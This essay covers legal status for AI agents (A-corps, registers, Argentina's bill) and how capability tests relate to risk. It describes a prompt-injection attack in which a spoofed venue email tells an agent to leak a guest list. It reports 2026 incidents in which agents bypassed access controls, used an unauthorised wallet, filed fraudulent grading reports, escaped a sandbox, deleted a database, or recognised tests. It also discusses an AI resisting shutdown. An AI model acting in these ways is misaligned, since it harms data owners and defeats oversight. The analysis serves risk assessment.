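In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued for AI rights on grounds that don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Their argument concerns capable systems whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to stop them. If neither side can trust the other, each has a reason to attack first.

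A small game shows the structure. The numbers are invented, with the people's result first and the AI's second.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking scores one point more whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1 point instead of 3. Now suppose trade gives each side 3 extra points as long as both stay peaceful. Peace then gives each side 6 points, while a surprise attack still gives only 4, so neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner.

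Trade needs legal support because an AI has no reason to work today for payment tomorrow if people can refuse to pay or take the money back. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims in court. They prefer these rights to a bare right not to be switched off, because trade gives people something to lose as well.

The argument is sound, but it has limits. In the second game, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. An AI strong enough to take everything at little risk might score more than 6 by attacking. The argument also applies only to systems with lasting goals of their own. The venue agent has no goal left once the room is booked, so there is nothing to offer it.

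### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, starts with the more ordinary problem of finding out which AI did something. In its example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses a cluster of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because somebody's agent has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the agent that approved the plan.

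Arbel and colleagues separate two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a stable unit with consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because agents will sometimes do harm that no user asked for or could have prevented. To deter such harm, a penalty has to reach whatever made the decision.

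The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, which the human owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to pay deposits of up to £200. An action taken without the certificate doesn't count as the A-corp's, so a venue would have no contract with the A-corp until it had seen a certificate.

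Thin identity follows directly, since every certificate leads to a registered owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AI systems need resources such as computing power, and the A-corp owns them. A manager that shared control with an agent pursuing different aims would see its money spent on those aims, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that want the same things. A-corps that choose badly will tend to run out of money, and those that survive should behave like single actors that respond to fines.

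The A-corp is probably weakest against conduct that needs no certificate. An agent has to show one to borrow money, but not to guess a router's password. In the FBI's case, the A-corp would help only if the agents had left a certificate somewhere, perhaps when they paid for computing. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, which would make it harder for uncertified agents to get resources.

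The theory of thick identity is also untested. Departments in human companies often work against one another for years, and competition may not remove such conflicts from A-corps any faster.

### The case against

Opponents object that the law can't punish an AI effectively. A court can't send it to prison, and a fine matters only to something that wants to keep its money. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this objection to a plan by Javier Milei, Argentina's president, to let AI systems run companies. Harari had also written that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that, if so, an AI would have more to lose than an executive facing prison and would probably stay within the law.

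Milei has found a real tension in Harari's position, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An AI desperate to avoid bankruptcy might take more risks as the money ran out, or commit fraud. Bankruptcy also needn't be like death. If the same model can open another company next week, it has lost only a registration fee and some stock. Thick identity is meant to solve this problem, which would have to be solved before the threat of bankruptcy could be much of a deterrent.

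Others worry that a separate legal status for agents could protect the businesses behind them, much as a company limits what its owners can lose. A business could keep the profits and leave the damage with an entity that has no money. In a small case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024, Air Canada suggested that it wasn't liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about a bereavement fare. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the passenger might have had to claim against a program with no money.

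Presidencia de la Nación presents the opposite view, that personhood protects victims because it identifies assets they can claim. This is true only when there are assets, and personhood is no improvement on current law if the victim could already sue a solvent company that used the agent.

The third worry is entrenched power. A company can last indefinitely, and one run by AI wouldn't need to recruit successors or divide its fortune among heirs. In the United States, companies can also spend money on political campaigns. Harari compared AI-run firms to the Dutch East India Company. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given that company an army and the right to sign treaties, whereas an ordinary firm has to compete. He also argued that AI should lead to more and smaller firms by making them cheaper to start. That prediction could be right, but lower startup costs don't prevent concentration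 if one firm's agents are much better than everyone else's. Human ownership, as in the A-corp, ensures that someone benefits from the wealth, but it may be only a few people.

### Registration and capital requirements

Several of these objections lose force if the agent has to have money before it acts. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
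- Standard registration makes it a recognised legal object and gives legal protections in return, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, a sum that somebody guarantees in case the agent causes a loss, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and programs can read.

A court could still "pierce the veil", which means making the owners pay personally if they abuse the arrangement.

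Simple arithmetic shows why the bond matters. Suppose an AI-run firm can gain £5,000 by skipping a safety check, with a 10% chance of causing £200,000 of damage. The average damage is £20,000, so the firm should do the check. But if the firm has only £10,000, that is the most it can lose, and its average loss is £1,000. Skipping the check still pays. In general, liability deters the firm only if

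*p* × min(*H*, *A*) > *G*

where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *A* is what a court can seize and *G* is the gain. Here *A* has to exceed £50,000. If the victim can prove the case only half the time, it has to exceed £100,000.

A bond of that size would deter careless firms, but it would also keep out small honest ones, which conflicts with Milei's hope for many small competitors. Insurance could reduce the problem. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect agents and charge more for reckless ones, and Werbach expects the register to supply the information insurers need.

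Werbach and the A-corp's supporters disagree about whether registration should be mandatory. Werbach thinks the legal protections would attract enough agents without a government mandate. But fraudsters have the least reason to join any voluntary scheme. It could still work if banks and venues refused to deal with unregistered agents, though a venue short of bookings may accept them anyway.

### The law as it stands

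In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

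Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals and features of the environment. Utah's 2024 law stops government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising it. Neither law is likely to stop someone from forming a company and running it on an AI's instructions, because the company is the legal person.

Argentina has come closest to the opposite approach. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei set out the plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026, with human shareholders allowed but not required. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law and introduce two new company forms. One is the automated company, which Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, describes as needing no employees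 for its ordinary operation. The other is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs according to a software protocol.

The bill relied on people more than Milei's description suggested. A DAO would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rules for automated companies seem to have been looser, and they attracted most of the criticism. At a Senate committee hearing on 11 August, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said the bill's only use was to limit businesspeople's liability (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). The committee's vice-president, Daniel Bensusán, objected that nobody would answer for harm (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades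 de IA*, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, had told senators in June that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026).

The government backed down on 19 August. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, either a human being or a legal entity. The final wording was still open. If it lets another company fill the role, a claimant may have to work through a chain of companies to find a human being.

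The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini. Even if it passes in its August form, the company will be the legal person and the AI will be its manager. This arrangement is closer to the A-corp than to the electronic persons of 2017, although the A-corp requires human owners and Milei's original plan did not.

### Recording status without scoring it

These rules can go in a table that anyone can check against the statutes.

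| Jurisdiction | Rule | Part of status affected | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Programs can form contracts for the people who use them | Contracts, on somebody's behalf | In force |
| Idaho | AI cannot have personhood | All rights in its own name | In force since 2022 |
| Delaware | A corporation's directors must be human | Contracts and property, through a company | In force |
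| European Union | Electronic persons would pay for damage | Liability | Suggested in 2017, never adopted |
| Argentina | AI could run a company that has a responsible person | Contracts and property, through a company | In committee in September 2026 |

A fuller version would record, for each jurisdiction, whether an agent can exercise each part of legal status for somebody else, through a company, in its own name or not at all. It would also give the date of the latest change. These entries describe authority, so a lawyer could update them without testing any agents.

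Including legal status in a skill score would make it a less accurate measure of skill. Suppose an index gave ten points out of 100 for legal status. If Argentina passed its bill, every agent that runs a company there could gain points, even one that can't fill in a booking form. The same model would lose those points in Idaho. A forecaster looking at the average would see capability jump even if no model had improved.

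Testers could measure a related skill, obtaining legal powers, which would belong on the list with the other skills. An agent might have to choose a type of company, complete the registration, find a person willing to act as director and keep the accounts in order. A tester could build an imitation company registry and count how often agents succeed.

Legal entries on the list help in judging risk, but more legal status can either raise or lower that risk. It can make an agent harder to stop. An owner can close their own account, but money in an AI-run company may be out of reach of everyone except a court, and the company can lawfully rent computers and hire staff in the meantime. Status can also reduce risk, because an agent that can earn money legally has less reason to steal it, and a registered firm with a bond has an address, a record of who owns it and something to lose.

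Which effect is larger depends on the details. Identity and a capital requirement mostly help victims, while property rights without either mostly help the agent and its owners. A single entry for "legal personhood" would hide this difference. It would also miss agents that have no legal status but work through a company that a person lends them. A regulator would learn more about those agents from bank records than from statutes.

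## How measured capability relates to risk

More legal status can make an agent either safer or more dangerous, as can many skills. Capability lists used for safety mostly assume that a higher score means more risk, and companies' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for skills that are useful mainly for causing harm, but much less reliable for ordinary skills and connections.

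### Combinations of harmless connections

Suppose the venue agent can read the guest list, which includes phone numbers and a note about a wheelchair. It can also send email, and it reads email from strangers because venues reply to its enquiries. An attacker posing as a venue sends a reply telling the agent to forward the guest list to another address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the data without breaking into anything.

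In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent all three of the following: private data, text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The combination is dangerous because the scaffold joins everything into one sequence of text, and models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's.

People can easily set up this combination by accident. A tool that only loads images from the web can send data out, because the agent can include the data in the address it requests. One GitHub connector had all three parts by itself, since it could read comments that anyone could write, open private projects and publish changes.

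The next table shows why adding up scores misses the danger. It rates four imaginary agents from 0 to 3 on each part.

| Agent | Private data | Strangers' text | Ways to send data out | Sum | Product | Could a hidden instruction steal private data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll assistant that emails staff | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | No, it never reads strangers' text |
| Web researcher that fills in forms | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | No, it has no private data |
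| Inbox summariser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No, it can't send anything out |
| Venue agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Yes |

All four agents have the same sum, but an attacker can steal from only one of them. A venue agent rated 1 on each part would have a sum of 3, half that of the others, and would still be the only one at risk. The theft requires all three parts, so a zero on any of them prevents it. Multiplying the ratings reflects this, although the exact products mean little because the ratings aren't probabilities. A team that assesses one capability at a time, as Singapore's ARC framework encourages, could rate all three connections as minor and overlook the risk they create together.

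Greater skill at recognising attacks reduces the risk, but not enough. Willison calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. If the venue agent receives ten malicious emails a month and has a 95% chance of resisting each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% in a month (1 − 0.95^10) and over 99% in a year. Real attackers would probably do better, since they can keep rewording a message until it works.

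Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that leak no data, such as a hidden instruction to pay a deposit to the wrong account. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details. It needs a person's approval before making a reservation or paying a deposit, and it can't visit web addresses it has made up.

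The rule is easy to check, which is a large advantage over a skill test, but its purpose is narrow. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. The payroll assistant, for example, satisfies the rule but could still send everyone the wrong payslip. Meta also says that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Reliability and accuracy

How often the payroll assistant sends the wrong payslip depends on its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures of them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. They left out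 the other 24 airline requests because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, actions and costs | Little improvement, and smaller models were often at least as consistent |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped with faults, but many were sensitive to rewording |
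| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence matched success rates better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

One measure of consistency separates reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of five at every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Both agents are right 60% of the time, but a team using the agent could learn which tasks to keep for a person only if the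 agent were consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability don't automatically improve together. However, the study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and didn't include models from autumn 2026.

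Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so one may be more reliable than the other. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right would also be reliable, because it would always be consistent, but they point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their safety score can also hide the difference between rare, severe violations and more frequent, minor ones. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a severe violation (rated 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one (rated 0.25) in 4%. A risk assessor therefore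 needs the probability and the average severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report those too.

### Simple questions, many times over

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related ones. They asked 18 models each question six times, without giving the models any tools. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

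The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. In every group of 16 attempts, each model got at least one right, but on average the models got all 16 right in only 85.8% of groups. Small differences between models on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the single-try measure and 29.4 points behind on the stricter one.

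A drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would cause. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models must therefore fail repeatedly on some questions and almost never on others, which makes their mistakes somewhat easier to anticipate. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which matters for an agent that reads dates and prices from screenshots.

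These figures aren't error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individuals working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group, but nobody tested whether they would get all 16 attempts right. The exam shows that a high score on single attempts can hide inconsistency, but it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

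### Why better reliability can raise or lower risk

Making an agent more reliable reduces accidents but also makes it more useful for deliberate misuse. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a failure at any of them alerts the victim. At 90% reliability per step, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 90% of the time. Now suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings for an events team, each with a single step that can go wrong. The same improvement cuts the number of wrong bookings from 100 to 10.

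An AI agent's unreliability gives little protection against a criminal who can try again. It helps most when a failure has consequences for the criminal, for example when a bank freezes the account after one suspicious payment.

Better reliability can also lead people to stop checking an agent's work. The ten remaining errors may do more damage than the earlier hundred if nobody is looking for them, or if the company has since raised the agent's spending limit. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable for work without human review.

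### What a capability list would have predicted in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, capable agents used their skills in ways nobody wanted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. In one, a government website refused a request from a model working on a research task. The model got around the site's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, though it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical.

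In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test. It used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a case from October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

Outsiders have reported incidents too. The Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

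An assessor with a list of dangerous capabilities would have predicted part of this. Cyber-offence has been on such lists since 2023, and a good test would have shown that the models could get past weak access controls. But such lists mostly concern attackers who want to do harm. An assessor could not tell from a cyber-offence score that a model would break into a website to finish ordinary research. The agent that hacked a gym's booking system also had a task that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls "innocuous".

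An engineer listing the agent's tools and accounts before the wallet test would have included its internet connection but had no reason to include a stranger's wallet. The model was skilled enough to turn that connection into further access. Limits on access therefore constrain a weak agent much more reliably than a strong one.

Some of the missing information about propensity already existed. OpenAI has acknowledged that before the attack on Hugging Face it saw "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Those signs may have seemed less important at the time than they do in hindsight. Still, an agent's getting around one refusal is better evidence of how it will treat the next than any hacking score.

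Training may have strengthened this tendency. In the hospital-data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. If so, training can make an agent both more skilled and more likely to cheat, and a capability score would show only the improvement in skill.

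OpenAI's response also suggests that information about models' access, propensity and monitoring matters when judging risk. Forlini reports that the company blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened security, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These measures change what models can reach and what they tend to do, or help people notice misbehaviour, without making the models less skilful.

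Propensity is hard to estimate from incidents, though. OpenAI's 19 cases come from an unknown number of runs, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate. The count is also probably too low, because three of the four latest cases happened in June and OpenAI learned of them only in August or September. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. That ratio probably reflects which documents the search covered and what each company publishes more than whose models behave worse.

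Testers can also study propensity directly by putting agents in situations where misbehaviour is possible. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in high-stakes scenarios. Such case studies show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary work. Even a very rare behaviour can matter at scale. If one task in a million led to a break-in and agents did ten million tasks a day, there would be about ten break-ins a day.

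Testing single actions isn't enough either. In expert comments that Scimex (2026) published in July, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that testers must evaluate an agent's whole course of action, because the danger in such an incident develops through a sequence of steps. Looking for a weakness, trying a password and copying a file can each be acceptable in some jobs. The venue agent could do nothing alarming at any one step and still end up with another customer's room.

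### When tests underestimate an agent

Every prediction of this kind starts from a test result, which can be too low, and one cause is weak elicitation. Kelly and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same questions with its reasoning set to low and then to maximum. It got all 16 attempts right in 35.3% of groups at the low setting and 67.6% at the maximum. A tester who used the low setting to save money would have reported about half the reliability the model was capable of.

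The size of the error is hard to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra lost about 18 points at the low setting, while Gemini 4 Neon lost nothing. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to try several settings.

The choice of measure also matters. Even at the low setting, Sonnet 5.5 got at least one of the 16 attempts right in over 99% of groups. An assessor worried about a criminal who can retry would use that figure, and the low setting would hardly have misled them. This is partly because the questions are simple. On hard tasks, extra reasoning can allow a model to succeed sometimes where it would otherwise never succeed.

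A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of skill. A model can hide a bad propensity just by behaving well until the test ends, but hiding a skill requires failing believably at many related tasks, including ones it would normally get most of the way through.

The incidents at OpenAI give some reason to think that tests can still catch bad behaviour, since the models used the wallet and attacked Hugging Face during tests. But OpenAI didn't design either test to check whether the models would steal or escape, and a model might be more careful in a scenario that looks like a test of its honesty.

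### Capability as an upper bound on harm

Defenders of capability lists can fairly reply that an agent can't cause a harm beyond its abilities, however much access it has and whatever it tends to do. A model's abilities also change slowly after training, while an owner can connect a wallet in minutes and a new instruction or situation can change the model's behaviour. If a model can't carry out an attack even with excellent tools and many attempts, an assessor can rule out that attack for any user.

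Tests of access and propensity can't offer this. A £200 card limit protects only the deployment that has it. An agent that behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs could still misbehave in up to about three of every 1,000, at 95% confidence. A criminal may also deliberately create situations the tests didn't cover. Failing 1,000 capability tests doesn't prove inability either, but testers can usually see how far the agent got. The safety margin is comfortable if the agent never gets past the first of ten steps, but not if it fails only at the last one.

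The bound holds only if the tests reveal nearly everything the agent can do. Testers therefore need to give the agent at least the tools, computing time and number of attempts that a determined attacker would have, and to check whether the model is holding back.

The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. A model's scaffold can change overnight even if its weights don't change for months, and a different scaffold greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Further training can also add skills, so the bound is weaker for a model whose weights anybody can download and modify. An assessor has to leave a margin for such improvements or repeat the tests when they happen.

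A missing skill reduces risk only if the agent can't get that skill elsewhere, so the relevant limit is what the agent can do with the people and software it could plausibly work with.

Finally, a low capability score is reassuring only if the harm requires skill. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Deleting a database can take one short command, so a low programming score would have been no reassurance. Permissions and backups limit this kind of accident, and a more capable agent might have been safer.

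Where these conditions hold, the bound is most useful for things agents still do badly. No model could load the washing machine in a test with a simulated humanoid, so an assessor can give little weight for now to harms that require such a robot to have skilful hands. An assessor can't discount break-ins to websites with weak access controls in the same way, because agents have already broken into such sites. For those, an assessor has to look at what the agent can reach and how it behaves when a site refuses its request.
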